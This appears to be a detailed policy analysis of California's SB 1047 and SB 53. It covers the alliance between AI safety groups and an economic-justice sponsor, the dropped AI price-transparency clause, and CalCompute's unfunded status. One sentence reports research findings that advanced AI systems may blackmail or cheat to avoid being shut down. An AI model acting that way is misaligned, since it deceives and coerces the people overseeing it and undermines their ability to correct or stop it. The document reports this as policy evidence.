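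Opponents used this connection to present SB 1047 as the project of a small group with strange beliefs. Goldman reported in Fortune that Open Philanthropy, a funder well known for its ties to effective altruism, supported the Center for AI Safety. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with links to the movement. From the New World, a site that collected arguments against the bill, quoted the journalist Tim Lee as saying that Hendrycks put the probability of an AI doomsday at 80%.

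Dean Ball, one of the bill's most prominent critics, made the charge at length in August 2024 in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He described effective altruists as living in an echo chamber of their own nonprofits, and said that almost all relevant parties outside it opposed the bill. He added that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the pro-housing campaign that Wiener had long championed. Hendrycks had also co-founded a startup that might sell compliance services if the bill passed, though he had since announced that he would give up his stake.

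Some of this is accurate. Calvin said openly that he had worked on the text, and Ball quoted him explaining that the Center for AI Safety set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. But sponsors ordinarily help draft bills in California. The housing money shows that Wiener and the movement's donors had shared a cause, not that they gave him his views on AI. The source of a group's money also doesn't determine whether the safety tests it proposes are sensible.

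The charge still hurt the bill politically, because it gave legislators a reason to see the bill as someone else's cause. After the veto, law professor Kevin Frazier said on the Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community.

An economic-justice partner could help with this problem in several ways, though these are inferences that no sponsor stated. ESCAA and its parent organization had built their reputation on guaranteed income and tax credits, which are unrelated to extinction. Scott Alexander joked on Astral Codex Ten that the parent organization "isn't part of our conspiracy". The parent organization said it had already won legislation in Sacramento, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was new. CalCompute offered legislators a public service in a bill that otherwise consisted mostly of duties and penalties.

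ESCAA also had an argument that people could agree with even if they rejected effective altruism or had never heard of it. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes Olle's complaint that the people deciding on AI safety were so few that they could "fit in a minivan".

The partnership gave the safety organizations little protection in the press. Goldman named Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety as supporters but not ESCAA. Ball also left ESCAA out, and mentioning it would have made it harder for him to say that nearly everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill. According to Calvin, Wiener approached all three groups, so the safety organizations may have welcomed ESCAA's reputation without having chosen it as a partner.

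### Ball's warning and Alexander's answer

Rob Wiblin, another 80,000 Hours host, had asked online whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. On September 30, the day after the veto, Ball warned AI safety advocates about turning to these allies next. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the option "an unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders".

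Ball expected such a coalition to demand rules for each use of AI, for example in hiring or lending, along with assessments and paperwork for uses that posed little danger. California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. He also feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause" and thought the movement would lose the qualities that made it worth listening to. He considered it pro-science and skeptical of massive state intervention in the economy, and said it had seen AI coming long before most people, including him. His evidence came from the last weeks of the SB 1047 campaign, when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some of them dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe but supported the bill because, he thought, they disliked AI.

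Ball did not name ESCAA, and it isn't a good example of the enemies of technology he feared, because it wanted a public computing cluster so that more people could build AI. But his complaint that SB 1047 was "biting off more than it could chew" does apply to ESCAA, since he listed public computing among the provisions that made the bill sweeping. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, perhaps on audits, whistleblowers or transparency.

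Alexander replied that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never ally with AI safety advocates. Socialists had accused them of helping technology companies, since warnings about AI's dangers also make it sound powerful. He thought safety advocates had answered this accusation by backing SB 1047, which showed they were "willing to stand up to Big Tech". He compared a coalition with socialists to the wartime alliance against the Nazis, from which the US and its European allies emerged with capitalism and democracy intact. He also doubted that Ball was offering much. Supporters had already weakened SB 1047 and its opponents had ignored the concessions, so he wanted Ball to show that a still weaker bill would win over anyone new.

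This answers the left's suspicions better than it answers Ball's worry about what the movement would become with such allies. Unlike a wartime alliance, which can break up after victory, a lobbying coalition has to agree on the next bill. SB 53 partly supports both men. Wiener began it with pieces of SB 1047, much as Ball had advised, and the finished law covers whistleblowers and transparency, two of the subjects on Ball's list. A smaller proposal could succeed where the large one had failed. But ESCAA was still a sponsor, CalCompute was still in the text, and SB 53 did not grow into the large bill Wiblin had described.

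### Discrimination, surveillance and jobs

Ball feared that safety advocates would take up the harms AI already causes, while some progressives objected that safety advocates were not doing so. Alex Hanna is head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google AI ethics researchers. She told CalMatters (2024) that SB 1047 showed California's legislators paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. She would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine, wanted legislators to rule out other uses too, such as AI that evaluates people at work.

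Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat who opposed SB 1047, wrote in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and workforce displacement. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, publicized her letter as part of its own case against the bill.

A related complaint is that a bill about catastrophes lends credibility to speculative fears. In his Current Affairs interview, Lovely described a common belief on the left that AI executives talk about extinction to promote their products or put off regulation, and he thought there was "some truth to this". If so, a progressive group that sponsors such a bill helps the companies advertise. The criticism could apply especially to ESCAA, which might have spent the same effort on wages or discrimination. However, Hanna, Dubal and Lofgren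 criticized the bill and the Legislature, not ESCAA.

AB 2930, the bill these critics wanted, seems to have failed for reasons other than competition from SB 1047. Introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, it would have required AI developers to assess the impact of their systems and set a $25,000 fine for each violation of its ban on discriminatory AI. She withdrew it in 2024 after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment. Technology companies lobbied against both AB 2930 and SB 1047, but nearly 100 companies from across the economy also opposed AB 2930, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. Dubal blamed the bill's failure on the technology companies' power.

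The comparison shows that keeping SB 1047 narrow helped the safety organizations avoid opposition. The bill placed its main duties on a handful of developers, so a health insurer or a dating company had little reason to fight it. A discrimination bill affects every business that uses AI to make decisions about people, so adding discrimination to SB 1047 would probably have drawn opposition from such businesses.

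Some of the people closest to AB 2930 also wanted SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for AB 2930, said that bill's failure was one reason for the "gaping holes" in California's AI rules, but also called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Calvin described Bauer-Kahan as "quite interested" in SB 1047, which her Assembly committee worked on at length. Wiener told Goldman that other bills already dealt with discrimination and deepfakes, and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." That answer was fair in July 2024 but less reassuring in September, after AB 2930 had failed.

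Left-wing magazines went further and argued that the two camps were on the same side. Lovely's cover story on AI for Jacobin, as he summarized it in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, argued that the quarrel over extinction and present-day harms distracts from a deeper conflict between people who want AI to earn more money and people who want it to reflect human values. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) took much the same view of SB 1047, arguing that the industry opposed the bill to avoid liability for harm.

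In The Nation, Lovely addressed the criticism that the bill was about science fiction. Wiener, Olle and Revanur all told him they were far more focused on catastrophes than on extinction. A cyberattack on a power grid could reach the bill's threshold for critical harm without any AI turning against humanity. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, had once thought most claims about AI's potential were hype. After the veto, he told Lovely that AI was "a very serious issue" regardless of one's view of how capable it might become.

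These replies come largely from Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin cover story and the article in The Nation and was the guest in the Current Affairs interview. Alexander acknowledged that Lovely is an effective altruist, one of the movement's few committed socialists. The three pieces are therefore weak evidence that the left as a whole had changed its mind, although Robinson had changed his and Jacobin had chosen to publish Lovely's work. Hanna and Hendrycks have a reason to cooperate because they share an opponent, but a legislature can't use that to decide which problem to take up first. The history of AB 2930 is a better answer to Hanna than the arguments in the magazines.

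Opponents of regulation also found it useful to point to present harms. Justin Hendrix said on the Tech Policy Press podcast that Hanna's criticism sounded "almost similar" to that of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought the bill catered to the fears of a few extreme think tanks. But Hanna wanted stricter rules on how police and government contractors use AI, while LeCun wanted SB 1047 to fail. Many businesses were fighting the discrimination bill, so a legislator could reasonably have questioned claims from business that discrimination deserved more attention.

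### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The debate shifted in 2025 because both camps faced a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked rules on discrimination as well as rules on catastrophes. Encode said it led five open letters against the ban in a month and a half, representing more than 150 organizations and more than 850 parents. The ban failed, and a few days later Olle cited its defeat as a reason for California to pass SB 53. President Trump's order against state AI laws that December gave the two camps a reason to keep working together.

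Safety advocates also had more evidence by mid-2025. In 2024, Calvin had relied mainly on expert warnings and uncertainty about what the next models could do. In the July 2025 statements on SB 53, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited findings that advanced AI systems can resort to blackmail and cheating, for instance to avoid being shut down. Those findings made Lofgren's word "hypothetical" harder to defend, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

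ESCAA's later choices don't fit the anti-technology coalition that Ball had feared. It partnered with Y Combinator on SB 1074, the 2026 bill against platforms that favor their own products, even though Y Combinator's chief executive had mocked SB 1047's supporters two years earlier. ESCAA seems to choose its allies bill by bill. The Economic Security Project's 2026 proposals were mostly about jobs, wages and competition, so the alliance had not shifted the group's agenda toward catastrophic risk.

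### What the partners could leave open

To co-sponsor SB 1047, a group had to think that AI might cause a disaster and that a company's promise was not enough protection, but it didn't have to share many other beliefs with effective altruists. Hendrycks could put the chance of doom at 80% while Olle and Revanur worried about disasters far short of extinction.

Calvin argued that the bill made sense even to someone who thought the risk was low. He argued that people insure their houses without expecting a fire, and that a developer would face no liability for harm if its model caused none. Rodriguez objected that the bill would cost money even if the danger never appeared. Calvin answered that testing costs little compared with training. On The Cognitive Revolution, he contrasted the bill with an international pause on AI, which he said appeals only to people with a particular view of where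 the technology is going. He said that published safety plans and whistleblower protections make sense under many different views.

Ball, a guest on the same episode, didn't think the bill was so neutral. He said liability could do real damage if progress stalls and AI turns out to be much like earlier software. An ambitious prosecutor might bring a case over a cyberattack in which the AI model's role was unclear, and one judge's bad opinion could set the standard for the whole country. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it is weaker against SB 53, which does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

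The partners didn't have to agree on whether AI progress is good, either. Calvin called himself "quite enthusiastic about AI", and Olle wanted more people to have the means to build it, while some of the bill's other supporters apparently wanted less of it. The duties on developers could appeal to people who hoped for slower progress, and CalCompute to those who hoped for faster progress.

The allies might have had more trouble agreeing on how many organizations should build advanced AI. Ball claimed that many effective altruists want to centralize its development under a single company or the government, but Calvin praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. If the safety organizations had asked for a single developer, they would have conflicted with ESCAA's campaign against monopoly. They could avoid the question because SB 1047 regulated the largest developers without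 limiting their number, and CalCompute was meant for people working on a much smaller scale.

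## What happened to the economic provisions between draft and law

SB 1047 began with two provisions about the market for AI, the price-transparency clause and CalCompute. Wiener removed the price clause in August 2024, and SB 53 did not bring it back. CalCompute became law as part of SB 53, but even the planning cannot officially start until the Legislature provides money, which it apparently had not done by early December 2026.

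| Date | Version | Price clause | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | SB 1047 as introduced | Public, uniform prices for covered models and computing clusters | Department of Technology hires consultants to create it |
| March 20, 2024 | SB 1047, first amendment | Clusters may favor public, academic and noncommercial research users | Same plan |
| June 2024 | SB 1047 in an Assembly committee | Still in the bill | Wiener agrees to work on a place in the state's university system |
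| August 15–19, 2024 | SB 1047 after late amendments | Removed | University of California becomes the preferred home |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 as sent to Newsom, who vetoed it | Absent | A 14-member consortium drafts a framework by January 1, 2026 |
| March 27, 2025 | SB 53, with whistleblower protections | Absent | Nearly the same text, due January 1, 2027 |
| July 8, 2025 | SB 53, with transparency duties added | Absent | Fixed numbers of seats for academics, labor, advocates and technologists |
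| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Absent | A framework, if the Legislature provides money |

### How the price clause would have worked

The clause was in the bill when Wiener introduced it on February 7, as Section 22605 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It applied to developers selling access to a covered model, meaning a model above the bill's computing threshold, and to operators of a "computing cluster" capable of 10^20 operations per second, which included only very large installations. Both had to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for a given quality and quantity of access, and to avoid "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access.

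Suppose a cloud company that owns such a cluster has invested in an AI developer, and rents that developer 1,000 chips for a month at half the price it charges a rival. ESCAA complained about this kind of favoritism in its 2024 letter. The clause would have required the company to publish one price for 1,000 chips and charge it to both customers. A startup could have looked up the price before signing a contract, instead of bargaining with a much larger seller and guessing what others paid.

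The clause would still have allowed much favoritism. It required uniform prices only at a given quantity, so a seller could have published a lower price per chip for very large orders, and the developers with the richest backers place the largest orders. Published prices would have had little effect on a company that trained its models on its own cluster, because it wasn't buying access. In a market with few sellers, public prices can also lead to higher prices, because each seller can see what the others charge and match their increases.

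The second half of the rule was vague. A ban on "unlawful" discrimination adds little to existing law, and the bill did not define "noncompetitive activity".

The bill's enforcement provisions fitted the pricing clause badly. The attorney general could sue, and a court could award damages to people harmed by a violation. But the bill set its main penalty as a share of the cost of developing "the covered model". That makes sense for a developer that skips a safety test, but little sense for a cloud company that overcharges a customer, since the company may never have developed a covered model. The rule for clusters even made prices subject to "the developer's terms of service", a phrase apparently copied from the rule for models, although the bill's definition of a developer excluded computing clusters.

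By March 20 the clause had an exception, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Operators of computing clusters could give free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies and academic institutions, or for noncommercial research. Without it, the bill would have made it hard for a cloud company to donate computing time to a university, even though one reason for creating CalCompute was that universities had too little of it.

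The exception did not cover startups or any access to models. In June 2026, Newsom announced that state agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at a 50% discount, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). If the clause had been law and had covered the model, Anthropic would probably have had to publish the same price for every buyer of the same quantity to make that offer.

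### Why the clause disappeared

The price rule lasted longer than one might expect for a provision so far from the bill's main subject. The bill had at least seven amended versions between March 20 and July 3, according to the dates in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the April text, and *Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation-tracking site LegiScan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the rule, with the same exception, in its June analysis.

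On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and asked for the removal of the uniform pricing requirement, among other changes that would win its support for SB 1047. The company wanted to cut the bill down to what it called the "safety core", which would require companies to publish safety plans and be honest about them, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that uniform pricing was unrelated to preventing catastrophes and might have "unintended consequences for market dynamics" in AI and cloud computing. It also had a stake in the requirement, since it expected to develop covered models and would have had to publish its own prices. Its long list of changes did not include CalCompute.

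In the amendments announced on August 15, Wiener removed the clause requiring uniform price schedules from developers and cloud providers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the change to "unintended consequences of the provision as drafted" that startups and larger companies had raised. LegiScan dates the next version of the bill to August 19. The final text skips from Section 22604 to Section 22606.

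Calvin did not name the companies or describe the consequences. Anthropic was very likely one of the larger companies, and his explanation repeats a phrase from its letter. Startups may have worried about losing the free computing credits that cloud companies give them to win their business. The March exception would not have preserved those credits, and a uniform price schedule might have ended them, raising costs for some of the small buyers the rule was meant to protect.

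Anthropic's request can't be the whole explanation, because Wiener refused other requests from the company, such as by keeping Section 22604, the identity checks on large cloud customers. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it wanted, and still listed the identity checks, but not prices, among its concerns. The price clause was probably easier to give up because, unlike the checks, it didn't serve the bill's safety purpose.

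The record doesn't show whether ESCAA, which had defended the clause, agreed to its removal.

### CalCompute in SB 1047

CalCompute survived all of SB 1047's amendments, though the final version differed from the first. In February 2024, the bill told the California Department of Technology to hire consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster". They would include people from national laboratories and public universities, as well as professional associations or private companies with a stake in the work. Their plan had to cover:

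- the existing cloud industry, including its "dominant cloud providers", how much computing power each had, and how they set prices;
- which projects would get access, and how to avoid harmful uses;
- what computing power and expertise the state could call on in an emergency or natural disaster;
- the state's spending on training technology workers, and whether CalCompute would help keep such workers in public jobs.

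By September, the bill assigned the planning to a consortium. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached Newsom, placed the consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the Department of Technology. Its 14 members would be AI experts and people from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public-interest groups and relevant state agencies. The bill no longer listed private companies, although one of their engineers might still have qualified as an expert.

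The consortium's task was to "develop a framework for the creation" of the cluster. This was less of a retreat from creating one in practice than the wording suggests, because the February consultants were also going to write a plan, and in both versions nothing could happen without money.

A less visible change had more to do with corporate power. Besides dropping its rule on AI prices, the final version of SB 1047 no longer required the planners to study dominant cloud providers or how they set prices. It called instead for a general survey of California's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure. A consortium could still have examined market power in that survey, but would not have had to.

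The final text gave labor a larger role. It included labor representatives among the consortium's possible members and required the consortium to follow labor law. It also called for "equitable pathways" into technology jobs and for advice on using the state's existing public employees. These additions fit the goals of an economic-justice group and of the unions that backed the bill, but the record doesn't show who asked for them.

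Wiener's 2023 outline had placed CalCompute in the state's public university system. The first draft of SB 1047 gave it to the Department of Technology instead and limited public universities to supplying some of the consultants. In June 2024, Wiener told the Assembly committee he would keep working on a place for CalCompute within the university system. Calvin's August summary said it was "being moved to the University of California system", but the bill's text only required the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to establish CalCompute within the university "to the extent possible". The university's constitutional independence may explain this caution, since the Legislature can't simply order it to run a new program.

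The bill did not specify who would get computing time. Its opening findings mentioned academic researchers and startups, while Calvin's summary mentioned open-source and academic research. The bill left the rules to the planners, first the consultants and later the consortium. This could have led to quite different projects, because a cluster for university scientists would need different rules from one that helped startups compete with large companies.

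SB 1047 also left the cluster's funding undecided. The February text let the Department of Technology accept private donations, grants and local funds on top of state money. The final text mentioned only private donations to the University of California, and only if the university became the host. Neither version specified an amount. Both made the CalCompute section take effect only "upon an appropriation", so even if Newsom had signed the bill, the Legislature would still have had to set aside money for CalCompute in the state budget.

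### The first months of SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener put CalCompute and the whistleblower protections into SB 53. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 53 in April 2025, the bill's subject line was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The CalCompute section was nearly the same as in SB 1047, but the consortium's report was due a year later, on January 1, 2027, and the money could come from any bill, not just the budget. Consortium members would be unpaid except for expenses, and the consortium would disband after submitting its report.

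The committee received no letters opposing this version. An earlier Senate committee had approved the bill 13 to 0, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0.

Newsom's expert group published its final report on June 17, and Wiener added the transparency duties for large developers on July 8. By July 16, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up this version, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. CalChamber and several technology trade groups would oppose it unless Wiener changed it. CalCompute probably wasn't the reason for the opposition, because it had been in the bill all along and Chamber of Progress had praised it in 2024.

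CalCompute, the provision ESCAA favored, therefore helped SB 53 advance in its first months, when the bill contained no rules on developers' safety plans. The whistleblower protections helped too. This was useful to the safety organizations because California's deadline for introducing new bills had passed in February, so by the time the experts reported in June, Wiener needed a bill that was already moving through the legislature. The senators' unanimous vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for a public cluster, since the plan would cost nothing unless they later chose to fund it.

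The July version also guaranteed three seats for labor organizations and three for public-interest advocates. Under the spring text, three officials picked members from a general list of backgrounds, with no set number of seats for either group.

In September, Wiener narrowed SB 53's safety duties to meet opponents' objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill had dropped a requirement for independent audits of developers, which would have begun in 2030, but kept the CalCompute consortium. As late as July, the bill's subject line had listed CalCompute first, but the final law is formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

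### What the law requires

CalCompute is now Section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. The process has four steps:

1. The Legislature appropriates money for the section, in the annual budget or another bill. Until it does, the section has no effect.
2. Three authorities choose the consortium. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight members, four from universities or national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labor organizations representing affected workers. The Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.
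3. The consortium writes a framework for a cluster that would support research benefiting the public and widen access to computing power. It must try to place the cluster within the University of California.
4. GovOps sends the consortium's report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium disbands.

The report must contain seven things:

- a survey of the state's existing cloud infrastructure;
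- the cost of building and running CalCompute, with possible sources of money;
- a proposal for governing and operating it;
- recommendations on who may use it and how to choose among projects;
- an analysis of the technology workforce, including fair ways into it;
- details of any proposed deals with outside organizations, including technology companies;
- advice on making use of the state's current employees.

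Awkwardly, the Legislature has to provide money before the consortium can tell it what CalCompute would cost. But because the members are unpaid and the law sets no minimum, a modest sum for expenses and staff might have been enough to start the work. The much larger decision, whether to buy and house the chips, would come after the report, and the section does not oblige the Legislature to go ahead.

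Newsom's Secretary of Government Operations picks eight of the 14 members, which would give his administration considerable influence over the plan. Labor and public-interest groups together have six seats, short of a majority. One of the public-interest members could come from an organization like ESCAA.

The law is firmer about ownership, requiring CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help people use it. This seems to rule out a program that only bought computing time from Amazon or Google and passed it on to researchers. The University of California may still accept donations for CalCompute if it becomes the host. The donation provision does not exclude AI or cloud companies, so a company whose market power worries ESCAA could help pay for the public alternative.

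ESCAA has said that SB 53 "creates CalCompute". This is true only in that the law gives the project a name, a purpose and some required features. The law does not create a computing cluster, and the planning body doesn't begin operating until money arrives. The Assembly committee also shortened the description in July 2025, writing that the consortium's job was "to create a public computing cluster". Wiener was more exact in the April analysis, saying the bill established "a process to create" one. ESCAA knew the bill well and could have used his wording. A reader who saw only its version would reasonably expect California to be building a public cluster.

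### What exists in December 2026

In spring 2026, the campaign for CalCompute was still trying to complete the first step. *Primary Documents*, from the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that was nominating people for the consortium, stated that the Legislature had not yet appropriated any money. The coalition's *What the Consortium Does* stated that, legally, nobody could form the official consortium until the Legislature did.

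The 2026–27 budget was the first regular budget after Newsom signed SB 53 and the last before the report's deadline. According to StateScoop, the state left CalCompute out during a budget review in May, presumably the governor's annual revision. Legislators could have restored the money before the fiscal year began in July, but GovOps was still recommending a way to pay for the project in November, so it seems they did not. There is also no record of private gifts for CalCompute, or of official appointments or meetings for the consortium named in the law.

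A private group calling itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium took up part of the work instead. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that his "independent community group" had been working with GovOps and decided to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said. The group appears to have grown out of the UC CalCompute Coalition. It includes researchers from seven California universities, some of them from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, and people from Empire AI, the New York project that Natalie Foster had cited as a model.

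The group plans to publish a report by January 1, the deadline in SB 53. The report will map who in California has computing power, who needs it and how they might share it, and will look at training programs for workers. Romo wants the group to maintain the map as a permanent service. This work overlaps with what the law asks for and could be useful to legislators. But the group's name makes it easy to mistake for the consortium in the law. Public officials would appoint that consortium's members, and three of its seats are for labor. GovOps' approval doesn't make up for either difference. If the report appears on time, California will have a study of public AI computing, produced by volunteers without the appropriation the law calls for.

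GovOps published recommendations on AI safety legislation on November 16. According to StateScoop, they call for a publicly owned and operated CalCompute that would let independent researchers test advanced AI systems, check whether safety measures work and look for security risks. The agency suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check developers' work. The surcharge would thus fund the part of SB 53 closest to ESCAA's economic program. But SB 53 does not create those fees, because Wiener dropped the audit requirement before the bill passed. The state would probably have to either pass another law requiring developers to use these organizations or rely on developers to hire them voluntarily.

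The agency's proposal gives CalCompute a purpose close to the one in the first draft of SB 1047, where research into the safe deployment of large models was a primary focus. Romo supports the recommendations but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the larger need. His goals are closer to ESCAA's case for a public option. He wants universities, nonprofits and community organizations to have computing power they could not otherwise afford, and communities to have some control over how companies develop the technology.

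California's public colleges are also exploring their own AI networks. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), a CalMatters article from late November, reported that the community college system was asking the state for $21 million next year to build a more independent AI network. The colleges said it would cost a fraction of what commercial services charge. The University of California was considering something similar but had made no formal proposal, and it had just announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. The college networks would have a narrower aim than CalCompute, providing in-house alternatives to commercial chatbots. If the Legislature funds the community colleges' request first, the state could be paying for public AI computing on campuses before CalCompute receives its first appropriation.

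## Whether safety rules and public compute check corporate power

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle said in a statement published by Economic Security Project that Big Tech's executives had until then held "full control of AI". She said the public could now hold developers accountable and had "an investment in the computing power" for AI that serves the public. The investment claim was premature, since California had put no money into CalCompute and apparently still has not. The accountability claim is open to the more basic objection, made by opponents of SB 1047, that safety rules would strengthen the largest companies by burdening their smaller rivals.

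### How rules could protect large companies

A compliance cost that is the same for every company is hardest on the smallest. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites research finding that companies in the European Union spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, before paying for certification. That is 7% of revenue for a startup that takes in $500,000, and 0.007% for a company that takes in $500 million. A startup facing such costs may drop a product or sell itself to a bigger firm, which leaves large companies with less competition even though the law was meant to restrain them. Critics of the AI bills called this regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

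The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed SB 1047 and has kept making this argument about state laws. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the firm says that bills in California and New York raise costs even for small developers with no ties to those states. It calls the startups and open-source developers it speaks for "Little Tech". a16z invests in startups, so it has money at stake, but it also has reason to know what they can afford.

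The industry group Chamber of Progress made a more technical argument that SB 1047 would favor large companies. An early draft of the bill treated newly trained models more strictly than "derivative" ones, which developers make by adapting an existing model. Anyone who trained a new model would have had to report safety incidents involving that model and any later version of it. According to the group's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, large companies favor derivative models while startups build new ones, so the bill would have given the largest players "an unfair advantage". This seems backward, because training a model from scratch is expensive and a startup usually saves money by adapting one that someone else has paid to train.

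That dependence supports a better argument, about open models. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported that users had downloaded Meta's open model, Llama, more than 300 million times. Meta said developers would be less willing to release such models if the law might hold them responsible for everything other people did with the models. SB 1047 could therefore hurt a startup far too small for the bill to cover. If Meta stopped giving Llama away, the startup would have to buy access to a closed model from a company like OpenAI or Google.

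Fei-Fei Li, who codirects Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, argued that SB 1047 would hurt academic and public research most. She argued that few people would build on the models it covered because of its shutdown requirement (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Kohler added that Li was reportedly developing her own AI startup. Li's objection still deserves weight because, like ESCAA, she wanted more research outside companies.

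### Whom the thresholds cover

SB 1047's sponsors answered the complaint that the bill would burden startups by pointing to its cost thresholds. In its later versions, SB 1047 covered a new model only if training it cost more than $100 million, and an adapted model only if the adaptation cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $2 million adapting Llama for hospitals would have been well below the second threshold. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably also afford to write a safety plan.

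SB 53 covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, cited experts who estimated that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. The bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Wiener raised this threshold from $100 million late in the 2025 session.

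A developer that passes the computing test but not the revenue test has much less to do. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its transparency report must give:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output the model supports;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Much of this information already appears on an ordinary product page. These smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower protections. But they don't have to publish a safety framework.

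The revenue test will matter more as chips improve and smaller companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations. A law with only the computing test would gradually cover those companies in full, while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with large sales. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether the definitions still make sense.

Some opponents of SB 53 complained that it spared small developers. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote to the committee that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a relatively small organization. CCIA has also objected, in comparing the California and New York laws, that both "inappropriately focus on large developers".

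The trade groups had a point about safety, which Newsom's expert group had also made. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a dangerous model under SB 53's lighter duties. But the trade groups, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, were asking for a change that would have made it harder for small developers to compete. A company hoping to use regulation against its rivals would want the heavier duties to apply to them, and the Legislature refused to make that change.

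The thresholds don't address the concern about open models, because that harm reaches startups indirectly. Wiener dealt with part of it by amending SB 1047 so that key requirements, including the shutdown duty, applied only to models "controlled by the developer". The original developer would not have needed a way to shut down copies that others had downloaded, but the threat of liability remained. SB 53 has neither a shutdown duty nor liability for harm, so it gives Meta far less reason to stop releasing models. The trade groups still wanted the law to state that developers have no duties for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

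In the LAist article, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, warned that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open models are now Chinese anyway, though this doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

### What the companies' positions show

If safety rules protect large AI companies, those companies should have wanted them. Most of them didn't.

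| Company or group | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the committee's lists |
| Anthropic | Measured support after amendments | Supported |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Opposed | Not on the committee's lists |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

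Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. OpenAI argued that California should leave rules on national security risks, such as biological weapons, to the federal government. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. He and Anthropic were the main exceptions to the opposition from developers the bill would likely have covered.

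Google and the others fought SB 1047 in public, which counts against the capture theory because it suggests they expected the bill to cost them more than any protection from competitors was worth. If a law cost Google $20 million a year but drove away competitors that would have taken $50 million of its profits, Google would come out $30 million ahead and should welcome the law, or at least keep quiet.

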